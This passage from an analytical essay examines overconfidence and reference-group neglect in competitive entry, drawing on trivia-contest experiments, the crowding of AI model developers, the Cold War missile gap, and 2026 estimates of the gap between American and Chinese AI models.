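|---|---|---|
| Share that should have chosen the easy quiz | 67% | 33% |
| Share that chose it | 70% | 64% |
| Average expected winnings of those who chose the easy quiz | $3.21 | $1.76 |
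| Average expected winnings of those who chose the hard quiz | $3.75 | $6.21 |

When the easy quiz carried the larger prize, the split was about right. The serious crowding occurred when the hard quiz carried the larger prize and most participants still chose the easy one. The difference in winnings arose partly because those who chose the hard quiz were better at it. But of the 107 people who chose the easy quiz across both versions, 74 would have had higher expected winnings on the hard one. Only 11 of the 53 who chose the hard quiz would have gained by switching.

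On average, participants underestimated their scores on the easy quiz, guessing 5.9 when they had scored 7.0. They correctly expected the easy quiz to be more popular than the hard one, but underestimated the difference. But they misjudged their rank, on average placing themselves too high on the easy quiz and slightly too low on the hard one. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, describe this difference between how people estimate their scores and how they estimate their rank as a general pattern.

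In a second experiment, Cain and colleagues let another 160 people decline both competitions in return for a 10% chance of $15. Only 15% did so, while 64% chose the easy quiz and 21% the hard one. Half of the participants had to estimate everyone's scores and choices before choosing. This made no difference: about 65% of them chose the easy quiz, compared with 64% of the others. Cain and colleagues concluded that people had thought about their rivals but underestimated them, so telling an entrepreneur to consider the competition may achieve little without better information about it.

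Experience may not solve the problem either. In an earlier experiment by Moore and Cain, participants received full feedback over 12 rounds and still entered easy contests too often.

Cain and colleagues also looked for the pattern in real industries. They asked 277 people, mostly from a university community, how well they understood what it takes to run a successful business in various industries, and treated the answers as a measure of how easy each industry seemed. They compared these ratings with American records of new firms in 118 industries. The industries that seemed easier had more new firms relative to their size, even after controlling for perceived barriers to entry. The ten that seemed easiest, including food stores and toy shops, averaged about 570 new firms a year for every 10,000 existing ones, compared with about 270 for the ten that seemed hardest, including metal mining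 and forestry.

These figures show more entry into industries that seem easy, but not that too many firms entered. Demand may have been growing faster there, or people may have thought an industry was easy because they had seen so many firms start up in it. The raters were also not the firms' founders. The evidence for a causal effect therefore has to come from the experiments.

### Which way the error should run

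The results suggest that overconfidence does not always lead to excess entry. Whether too many or too few enter should depend on how hard the field looks to potential entrants. In a hypothetical round of Camerer and Lovallo's game, there are 14 potential entrants and the capacity is 4, so the market breaks even with 9 entrants. If the test looks easy, 12 of them might expect to do better than most and enter, making a total loss of 80 − 50 = $30. If the test looks hard, perhaps only 5 enter, making a total profit of $40. A sixth entrant of average ability could then have expected to earn (50 − 20) ÷ 6 = $5, so those who stayed out missed an opportunity.

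The second error is harder to see, because companies that were never founded leave no record of failure. Founders who do enter a hard field may also sound as confident as those in an easy one. In Cain and colleagues' second experiment, people who chose the hard quiz estimated their own score at 5.3 and the average at 5.1, although most people placed themselves below average on that quiz. Those who doubted themselves had chosen not to take it. Interviews with founders in a hard field could therefore suggest widespread overconfidence even when too few people had entered.

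Entrants' confidence is therefore poor evidence that a market is overcrowded, in AI or any other industry. A proper test would measure how hard the field looked before companies entered and whether the entrants as a group earned enough to justify their investment. It would also have to account for the size of the top prize, because a single very large prize could draw many companies into a field that everyone considers hard.

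The prediction also applies to changes over time. When a new tool or lower costs make a field easier for everyone, the shared-circumstance effect should draw in more companies than the extra profits can support. When the field becomes harder for everyone, some companies should give up even though their rank has not changed.

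## Developers entering the frontier of AI and predicting their own rank

ChatGPT made large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, look both achievable and popular. Its developer, OpenAI, released it in November 2022 and followed it in March 2023 with GPT-4, which was well ahead of every other model. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted 16 laboratories whose models had passed the original GPT-4 by November 2024. They relied on the LMSYS ranking, in which users judge which of two models gave the better answer. Its scores work like chess ratings, so a difference in score of Δ translates into a chance of winning a comparison:

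chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

| Developer of the model | Score, November 2024 | Chance that OpenAI's best model gives the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1340 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1303 | 55% |
| xAI | 1290 | 57% |
| Anthropic | 1286 | 58% |
| OpenAI (original GPT-4) | 1186 | 71% |

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and it reached the top three within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra concluded that anyone willing to spend enough could challenge the leaders. However, one success is weak evidence of a typical entrant's chances.

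The rush was especially large in China. Companies, universities and research institutes there launched about 130 large language models between 2019 and July 2023, according to a consultancy's figures in Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023). About nine a month appeared in the first seven months of 2023, 64 in all, compared with fewer than two a month over the previous four years. By mid-2024 China had more than 300 models. Colville reports in *Hundred Model War* that government statisticians thought only about 100 were substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT.

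This is roughly what you would expect from the experiments on easy and hard markets. ChatGPT had shown that a good chatbot was possible, and Colville notes that many Chinese developers built on OpenAI's technology, so the task looked easier than before. But ChatGPT also revealed large demand for chatbots, which would have attracted new developers even if they had judged their rivals perfectly.

### Who left and who stayed

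Investors expected many of the Chinese developers to fail. In September 2023, The Japan Times reported their warnings that rising costs and pressure on profits would soon cause a shakeout. In 2024, a partner at a Chinese venture capital firm predicted that only a dozen of more than 200 models would still be top tier by the end of the year (Deng, *China’s AI industry faces shakeout, leaving only a dozen top tier LLMs*).

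Six start-ups rose to prominence and became known as the "little tigers": Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. Caixin (2025) reported that several of them had stopped competing to build general-purpose models by the end of 2025. Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot continued despite heavy losses. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan, more than 12 times its revenue of 191 million.

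Larger companies absorbed some start-ups without formally buying them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.AI. The German start-up Aleph Alpha gave up building its own large models in mid-2024, The Logic reported, and in April 2026 agreed to join the Canadian developer Cohere.

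AI21, once Israel's main hope in AI, lasted longer. In May 2026 it dismissed 110 of its 180 employees and stopped developing its Jamba models. Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* puts AI21's annual revenue at under $50 million, compared with annualised revenue of about $400 million at the French developer Mistral and $200 million at Cohere.

The leading group changed much less. In March 2026 Musk named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the developers xAI had to catch, and those three were already among the top four in November 2024. xAI merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in early 2026.

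### Whether too many developers entered

The market for large models has room for few profitable developers. Training a model is expensive, but running it is comparatively cheap. If customers see two models as interchangeable, the developers have reason to undercut each other until the price covers only running costs and neither recovers the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this point in 2024. Meta was giving its Llama models away, and Chinese developers were cutting prices to attract customers.

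Robin Li, the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said in July 2024 that the contest to build AI models had caused "a huge waste of resources, especially computing power". He was not neutral, since Baidu had its own model and stood to gain if others gave up. He also thought that the many competing models had helped China catch up.

China therefore probably had more general-purpose models than the market could support, but that does not show that their developers overestimated themselves. Reference-group neglect, the error that Camerer and Lovallo suspected in their players, may have caused the crowding. Developers could also have entered AI for at least three other reasons, each of which implies something different about the forecasts they would have made.

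| Reason for entering | Entrant's forecast of industry profit | Entrant's forecast for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-group neglect | Too low for the average entrant to make money | A profit, because it expects to outrank the others |
| A very large prize | Very high in total, but nearly all for a few winners | Probably a loss, with a small chance of a fortune |
| Cheap capital | Possibly a loss, which would fall mostly on investors | Founders and staff do well even if the company fails |
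| Strategic or national aims | Possibly a loss | The model may lose money but brings benefits elsewhere |

No AI developer appears to have published a forecast of its own rank when it entered the frontier. Osawa reported for The Information that the filings Zhipu and MiniMax made before going public revealed the difficulties of smaller developers. But a company that sensibly took a long shot could show the same early losses as one that overrated itself.

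A few remarks provide indirect evidence. In March 2023 an unnamed Chinese entrepreneur said on a podcast that everyone knew China needed its own large model and that competition would eventually leave only a few strong ones. He evidently expected many competitors, as did most players in the Camerer–Lovallo game. To tell whether he and his rivals overrated themselves, we would need to know what chance each gave itself of surviving. If 100 developers compete for five places, their chances should average 5%, so an average estimate of 20% would be too high because it implies 20 survivors.

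The potential profit could justify entry even with a 5% chance of success. Korinek and Vipra cite projections that generative AI could underpin 7 to 10% of the world economy within a decade, although the market was worth only about $3 billion in 2023. Suppose that success would eventually bring a developer $100 billion in profit. A 1% chance of that is worth $1 billion on average, more than seven times the estimated $130 million in computing costs to train Gemini Ultra, Google's leading model of 2023. But the cost of training one model understates the cost of competing, because a developer must train one model after another to stay competitive, and spending on computing power for the leading models was roughly tripling every year.

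Easy funding clearly mattered at AI21, which raised $200 million in 2023, when investors were funding almost anything connected with AI. Investors then became more selective, and AI21 never completed another large round, while its competitors continued to raise enormous sums. Without that money, it could not keep up. The Inflection deal shows that staff could also do well when their start-up gave up.

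Strategic and national motives are the best documented. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could give away Llama without undercutting its main business. In China, another unnamed entrepreneur told a reporter that a company without its own model would look as if it wasn't "very active". Colville concludes that many companies launched one to appear to meet political demands. Fortune (2026) reports that governments from Canada to South Korea are similarly interested in "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a country or region controls itself. Cohere's takeover of Aleph Alpha had political backing from Germany and Canada, and the German retail group Schwarz invested $600 million, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*.

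These motives could explain most of the entry even if developers predicted their rank correctly, though reference-group neglect may have added to it. The count of 130 Chinese models overstates the number of businesses that entered, because it includes models from universities and institutes that did not need to make a profit.

### What developers predicted about their own rank

Developers' predictions about their own models are a more direct test. Musk has made many, often with dates. In July 2024 he said xAI would train the world's most powerful AI "by every metric" by December, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk promises "world's most powerful AI by every metric by December"* (2024). He was probably referring to Grok 3. In November, xAI's best public model ranked third on LMSYS. Grok 3 was still unreleased in mid-February 2025, when Musk said it outperformed everything available, according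 to Bloomberg's *Musk Says xAI's 'Scary Smart' Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025). xAI released it later that month.

In August 2025 Musk announced that Grok 5 would be out by the end of the year and would be "crushingly good" (Kanchwala, 2025, *Elon Musk Claims Grok 4 Better Than ChatGPT-5*). In November 2026 he was still describing it as a future model.

These delays alone do not show that Musk misjudged xAI's rank, and xAI did sometimes lead. *xAI to Match Rivals This Year, Then Leap Light-Years Ahead, Says Musk*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that late in 2025 xAI's models briefly beat Google's and OpenAI's on important tests, until Google's Gemini 3 overtook them. It also reports that in March 2026, after a user of the social network X wrote that xAI and Meta were seven months behind the leaders, Musk replied that xAI would catch up within the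 year and then get so far ahead that people would need a space telescope to see who was second.

The first half of the prediction came partly true. In August 2026, Grok 4.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 tied for first on an independent index of how well models carry out multi-step tasks, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). The second half had not come true by November, when Musk said that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), he predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, which means by early 2027.

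Musk has judged xAI's current position more accurately than its future one. In September 2026 he put Grok 4.7 about level with Opus 5.0 and below Opus 5.1, a modest estimate, since Grok 4.6 had already tied with Opus 5 on one index. 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reports that he also said Grok 4.9 might match the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Grok 5 might surpass everything then available.

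The last forecast compares xAI's future model with its rivals' current ones. Suppose xAI's best model scores 90 on some test, a rival's scores 100, and both companies gain 5 points a month. In three months xAI's model will score 105, better than anything available today, but the rival's will score 115. Musk could be right about his own model and xAI would still be 10 points behind. Something like this happened in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic had moved on to Opus 5.5 by the time Grok 4.8 was nearly ready.

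All AI developers benefit to some extent from rapid progress in the field, so the shared-circumstance effect would lead each to expect to gain ground. But Musk's optimism did not rise and fall with conditions. He made his boldest prediction days after most of xAI's original founders had left, and in the same week he said the company needed rebuilding from its foundations. His optimism looks more like salesmanship or temperament than a reaction to shared good news.

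Meta also fell short of a public ambition. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta fell behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that year, according to Goldman (2026). Finviz reported that Meta's chief technology officer called Llama 4 a "disappointment" that "wasn't amazing at anything". However, Zuckerberg had stated a goal, and may never have thought Meta was likely to reach it.

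In interviews published in January by Caixin (2025), the founders of China's six little tigers said that Chinese models had almost caught up with OpenAI's on some measures. They may have been right, but several of their companies stopped competing within a year. A developer can be close to the leader in capability and still lack the money or customers to continue.

These examples probably exaggerate developers' overconfidence, because journalists report promises to lead the world and a company that expects to come fourth has little reason to announce it. A fair test would collect every developer's private forecasts on the same date and compare them with one later ranking.

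### Alarms over a rival's release

Google and OpenAI have each declared a "code red" in response to a rival's success. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) compares the two declarations. Google declared its code red after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that the chatbot could threaten the future of the company's search engine. Until then, most observers had regarded Google as the world leader in AI research. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design that modern language models are based on.

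Pichai later said that Google had been working on a chatbot and might have launched it within a few months, but that it still had many problems. The alarm was therefore reasonable as a judgment about products, even though Google remained strong in research. Google took until December 2023 to release its first Gemini model, which was soon ridiculed for inaccurate images. By November 2024 Google was second on the LMSYS ranking, and a year later it released Gemini 3, which did well on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning about images and text.

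Gemini 3 prompted a "code red" at OpenAI. On 1 December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. He asked them to put off other work, including advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Eight days later, OpenAI's chief operating officer said the code red would force the company to focus, according to Nolan's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company* (2025).

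OpenAI was still ahead in users, with 800 million a week for ChatGPT against 650 million a month for Gemini. Altman's memo also promised staff a new model within a week that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests, so he was not conceding the lead in capability for long. OpenAI was still among the leaders in September 2026, when Musk, despite feuding with Altman, named its GPT-6 Astra as one of the models that xAI hoped to match.

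Neither alarm clearly shows that a company underplaced itself. A rival's strong release is evidence of the rival's ability, so even a company that judged both sides correctly would become less confident. The later recoveries do not prove the alarms wrong, because the alarms may have helped cause them. A manager may also sound an alarm without expecting to lose. If postponing some projects does little harm and ignoring a serious rival could mean losing the market, even a modest risk justifies the delay.

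The alarms don't fit the simplest form of egocentrism, in which a company pays too little attention to its rivals and reacts too weakly. Focalism could explain a strong reaction, because a major release leads everyone to ask what the rival can do.

### Why developers cannot easily see where they stand

Each developer knows its own unreleased models but usually sees only its rivals' public ones. Suppose two equally advanced companies each have an internal model six months ahead of their latest public one. If each compares its internal model with the other's public one, both will conclude that they lead by six months. A company can avoid this error, even without access to its rival's internal models, by assuming that the rival also has a better model than it has released.

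Public rankings are a limited guide to a developer's position because the order can depend on who released a model last. In November 2024, all four leading developers had released or updated their top model within the previous three months, and OpenAI had repeatedly issued an update shortly after losing first place. Different tests also measure different abilities. In another passage quoted by Willison, from a podcast interview published in April 2025, Zuckerberg cautioned against relying on some benchmarks and said Meta would judge itself mainly by its products. His caution was reasonable, though Meta also had a reason to play down rankings it was not winning.

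Executives' public statements are also meant to persuade investors and researchers. Musk made his telescope remark when xAI was losing founders, hiring new researchers and reportedly considering going public. At the time of its alarm, OpenAI was hoping to raise another $100 billion and had lost dozens of its leading researchers to competitors. Even an internal memo is an imperfect record of what a chief executive believes, because it has to motivate staff and may reach the press within a day, as Altman's did.

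Statements and decisions that go against a company's interest are more reliable. Musk's admission about Grok 4.8 did nothing to help him sell it. According to *Elon Musk dobla las manos* (Miranda, 2026), he had confirmed a month earlier that a product called Grok Bot would use Claude Opus 5.5 and other companies' models for tasks they specialised in. A developer that builds a rival's model into its own product probably believes the rival is ahead, at least for those tasks.

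## The missile gap: a government's estimate checked against the facts

A developer that misjudges its rivals' unreleased models may never learn how wrong it was, but the forecasts behind the "missile gap" can be checked. Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building a large lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads from one country to the other. American intelligence agencies put their forecasts in writing, and the government later declassified them. Analysts also worked out what the Soviet Union had actually deployed, which in mid-1961 was four ICBM launchers.

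### From bombers to missiles

The error began with aircraft, as Fred Kaplan recounts in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's CIA collection, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In July 1955, American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bison long-range bombers. Air Force Intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed, added assumptions about factory space and working shifts, and concluded that the Soviet Union could have about 500 within a few years. CIA economists grew doubtful when they found that the planes' tail numbers ended only in 0 to 4, which suggested that the factory was building bombers in batches of five rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed. Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150 heavy bombers, apart from about 50 fitted out as tankers.

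In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. By the end of the year, American intelligence agencies were forecasting up to 500 Soviet ICBMs. Garthoff says the forecast was for mid-1961, while Kaplan says it was for the end of 1962, or a year earlier if the Soviet Union rushed. Kaplan found no solid evidence for the number. He believes the Air Force took an earlier figure of 500 bombers and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs".

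The United States planned to have 65 Atlas missiles ready by 1961. Americans were therefore comparing what their country planned to build with what the Soviet Union might manage to build, which would have made almost any country look behind.

### How the estimates fell

In August 1959 a panel of engineers and officers reviewed the evidence for the CIA. They had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests since their last meeting, but there had been only 15. They concluded that the Soviet Union was working at a deliberate pace, and most agencies lowered their forecasts.

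The agencies still disagreed, and their joint estimate of August 1960 contained three rival forecasts and 36 dissenting footnotes. The table shows how many launchers each side expected. The 1960 figures come from an internal memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and those for September 1961 come from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The rest come from a formerly secret CIA history in Bird and Bird's collection.

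| Launchers in | Estimate made in | CIA | Army and Navy | Air Force | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 (September for CIA, Army and Navy) | September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 | 4 (mid-1961) |
| Mid-1963 | August 1960 | 400 | 200 | 700 | 91 |
| Mid-1963 | June 1961 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 | 91 |
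| Mid-1963 | September 1961 | 75–125 | 75–125 | about 250 | 91 |

Most of the change in the estimate came from satellite photographs. The first successful mission of the Corona programme, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. But to show that there were no missile sites beyond those already found, analysts needed photographs of every likely area. By September 1961 the agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half of the likeliest areas. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, had also told them that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing.

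The agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had chosen to deploy only a few of its cumbersome first ICBMs while it developed a better one. The United States already had about forty ICBMs, according to Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). Ellsberg also recalled that the 1961 estimate credited the Soviet Union with exactly four ICBMs, but the September text gives 10 to 25 launchers, and the figure of four comes from later analysis.

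### Interests, worst cases, bluff and elections

The ranking of the forecasts by size matches the interests of the armed services. A large Soviet missile force would have justified more American bombers and missiles, and so more money for the Air Force and less for the Army and Navy. Kaplan reports that the Army and Navy based their low estimates on the same data everyone else used.

The Navy's lower estimates of Soviet missiles may have been close to the truth because the Navy habitually underrated the Soviet Union, not because its analysts were better. Keith Brewer, the head of naval intelligence, had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. He had worked on the American bomb and could not imagine that another country could build one.

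Service interests also don't explain the CIA's forecasts, since the CIA had no missile force to pay for. Garthoff puts more weight on worst-case planning. Analysts believed that underestimating the threat could lead to defeat, while overestimating it would only mean buying more defense than the country needed. A cautious government can sensibly prepare for 400 missiles while expecting 50, but readers are misled if its forecasters write down 400 and they take that as the likely number.

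Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, made this kind of mistake. They had seen forecasts of 500 Soviet missiles, so they thought they were being careful when they tested their conclusions against attacks with only 150 or 250. RAND got its estimates from the Air Force and did not know that other agencies expected as few as 50.

Soviet bluffing made the American estimates worse. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. But the bluffing doesn't fully explain the error, because the Army and Navy heard the same boasts as the Air Force, and most agencies lowered their forecasts within a year of the speech. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and were more accurate about ICBMs, though they did poorly on medium-range missiles for most of the period.

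Electoral politics explains the publicity about the missile gap better than it explains the forecasts. Senator Stuart Symington, who was preparing to run for president, accused the government of understating the danger. One of his informants worked for the company that made the Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* concludes that he consistently misdescribed the trend. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, Kennedy had received an intelligence briefing in July of that year that covered Soviet missiles. But the forecasts were secret, and President Eisenhower's administration had good reason to prefer low ones because the gap embarrassed it.

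### Did Americans look too much at their own weaknesses?

Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, argue that most known psychological biases make threats look worse and compromise look less attractive. For example, people tend to attribute a rival's hostile behaviour to its character and overlook the pressures it faces. American analysts did keep their view of Soviet aims when the bomber forecast failed, and expected an attack by missiles instead. However, Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that nobody can prove a bias caused any particular decision. They also list overconfidence about one's own military strength, which would have led analysts to see an American lead in missiles.

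The shared-circumstance effect at least predicts pessimism, since long-range missiles were difficult for both countries to develop. Bird and Bird write that publicised launch failures and pessimism about American missiles shaped the American side of the comparison. Soviet failures were much harder to see. In January 1960 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told senators that the agency did not know how many Soviet missiles had failed before launch. That October a new Soviet ICBM exploded on the ground, killing or injuring hundreds of people. Moscow Radio reported only that the commander of the missile forces had died in an air crash.

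Secrecy alone could have produced this pessimism, even in people who weighed both sides equally. To show egocentrism, we would need evidence that Americans neglected something they already knew, and the best candidate is their own experience of building missiles. Thomas Lanphier, Symington's informant at the missile company, knew that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready. When Dulles told him in August 1958 that the Soviet Union had tested six, Lanphier concluded that the CIA had missed some. Over the following months, the CIA reached the better conclusion that the forecast was wrong.

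Two CIA analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, later used information from American contractors to work out what a force of 500 missiles would require. The requirements included up to 500,000 construction workers, and the analysts found no trace of such an effort. They thus treated American difficulties as a reason to lower the estimate of Soviet strength, as a competitor should when both sides face the same constraint. It is less clear that analysts had neglected this knowledge before. Kaplan writes that they were still learning how complicated a missile base was, so they may have applied the lesson soon after they learned it.

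A different kind of self-centredness, rather than worst-case planning, explains why American analysts underestimated Soviet medium-range weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) argues that they assumed the Soviet Union shared their country's interest in long-range weapons, when its planners thought as a continental power and favoured shorter ranges. In September 1961 the US intelligence agencies counted 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, mostly within reach of Europe, and admitted that Soviet planners wanted more such missiles than the agencies had supposed. The agencies had made the same error with bombers. Garthoff notes that they overestimated heavy bombers, which could reach the United States, but underestimated medium bombers between 1954 and 1957.

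Worst-case planning should have inflated the estimates for both kinds of weapon. The difference makes sense if Americans assumed that their rival's main effort was aimed at them, though the Air Force also had more to gain from threats that justified its own long-range forces. The American analysts filled the gaps in their knowledge with assumptions drawn from their own country, a habit analysts call mirror-imaging. It differs from the egocentrism in the trivia games because the American analysts also studied their opponent closely.

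Focalism may also have contributed, since the agencies' task was to estimate Soviet strength. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials and found that the officials were overconfident and too readily accepted false statements as true. Officials who accept claims too readily will tend to say a threat exists when asked whether it does.

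Attention to American weaknesses therefore helps explain why the public found the gap believable, but it adds little to the explanation of the forecasts. None of the psychological accounts explains why the Air Force's numbers were so much higher than the Navy's. If missing information had been the only problem, the satellite photographs should have brought the services' forecasts closer together. All the forecasts fell, but the Air Force's was still at least twice as high as any other.

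### The German atomic bomb

American scientists had misjudged a rival before. Many of those who joined the Manhattan Project feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. But in June 1942 Germany decided against an all-out effort, because its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years and the army needed the materials and workers sooner.

The Americans learned only in November 1944 that the German nuclear project was still at an early stage. The evidence was in papers found in Strasbourg by Alsos, a scientific intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies across Europe. The Manhattan Project continued anyway and tested a bomb in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered. By then the United States planned to use the weapon against Japan.

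The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project once the German threat had gone. He later recalled thinking that if the bomb was taking the Americans so long, his fear that Germany would build it first was groundless. He had realized that what was hard for his own side was probably hard for its rival too.

### What the episodes imply for new arms races

In their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl use both episodes to warn against rushing to match a rival that may not be racing. They argue that the American missile programme hastened the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning. The Manhattan Project also helped the Soviet Union get a bomb sooner, because Soviet spies stole its secrets. Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how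 little they knew about Germany. They advise gathering more intelligence and distrusting alarm, including what they considered overheated warnings of an "AI gap" with China. They wrote in 2022, when the American lead in AI was larger than recent estimates suggest it is now.

One reply is that the two cases chosen both involve a rival that turned out to be weak. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Albert Wohlstetter (1974) argued that the United States later underestimated Soviet deployments of missiles and bombers for far longer than the roughly three years in which it expected a missile gap. He had been one of RAND's leading voices on the Soviet threat, so he was defending his own side of the argument. But Garthoff also lists several underestimates from the 1950s, including those of Soviet ground forces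 and military spending. He adds that the Soviet Union did deploy the 1,450 ICBMs that the Air Force had forecast for 1966, but not until 1971.

These counterexamples disprove any rule that rivals are always weaker than they look. They are a weaker objection to Belfield and Ruhl's advice to get better intelligence, because better intelligence corrects both overestimates and underestimates. Such intelligence will be harder to get for AI, because a satellite can photograph a missile launcher but can't show what an unreleased model can do. Belfield and Ruhl also point out that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily.

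Governments can also check whether their earlier alarms were justified. When talk of a missile gap spread in 1958, Eisenhower asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out why the Soviet bombers forecast earlier had never appeared. Goodpaster reported that the forecasts had assumed a second factory, which the Soviet Union never built, and production rates that proved wrong. Kaplan writes that this finding gave Eisenhower the confidence to resist the new alarm, two years before the first satellite photographs.

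## Estimates of the distance between American and Chinese models

Outsiders can test an AI model once its developer releases it, so claims about the American lead over China are easier to check than forecasts of Soviet missiles were. Even so, estimates of the lead in 2026 ranged from a few weeks to ten months.

On 5 October, Jake Sullivan estimated the gap between American and Chinese models at about six months. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, reported the same day that the best Chinese model scored only 3% lower than the best American one. Both could be right, because Sullivan was estimating time and Lea was comparing test scores.

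### Where the 3% came from

Many readers saw the 3% figure in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), which credited Lea's report. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) says that Lea used LiveBench, which ranks models on questions, puzzles and other tasks. V4.1 Flash, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in September, scored 81.1, and the best American model, from Anthropic, scored 83.4. The difference of 2.3 points is 2.8% of the higher score.

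V4.1 Flash still ranked only sixth, because the top six models were so close together. Just three of the top 15 were Chinese.

Lea estimated the gap between American and Chinese models at 15% at the start of the year and 9% in May. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports his June estimate as 6%. He thought the trend cast doubt on how long the United States could stay ahead, but warned that such rankings keep changing.

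### Turning scores into months

Researchers usually measure the lag in months by finding when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. Many compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American, so this comparison is a rough guide to the national gap.

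The estimated lag between American and Chinese models depends on the date chosen for measuring it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on 3 December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), when the lag was 52 days. If the lag is measured to the current date, it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, even if neither country's developers release anything.

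All three figures measure past delays and do not show how long Chinese developers will take to match the current best American model. On 3 December that was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 to Kimi's 337. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* had predicted that open models would catch up with the frontier that day, but Raschka found them 93 days behind.

The choice of tests matters even more. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government, evaluated another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April. DeepSeek's own results suggested the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind, using nine tests in five fields. CAISI had committed to these tests in advance, and two of them were not public.

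*How far behind are open models* found a similar pattern across 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. A likely reason is that some developers train their models on public test questions or very similar tasks. Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. Testers often use outside companies to host open models to keep the questions secret, and these companies may run the models badly.

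Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking and estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI later found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, and concluded that the gap had stayed about the same.

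The table also includes personal judgments from Sullivan, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, and Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, whom China Daily quoted.

| Estimate | Date in 2026 | Measure | American or closed-model lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own data, as read by CAISI | May | Tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
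| CAISI | May | Nine tests in five fields | About 8 months |
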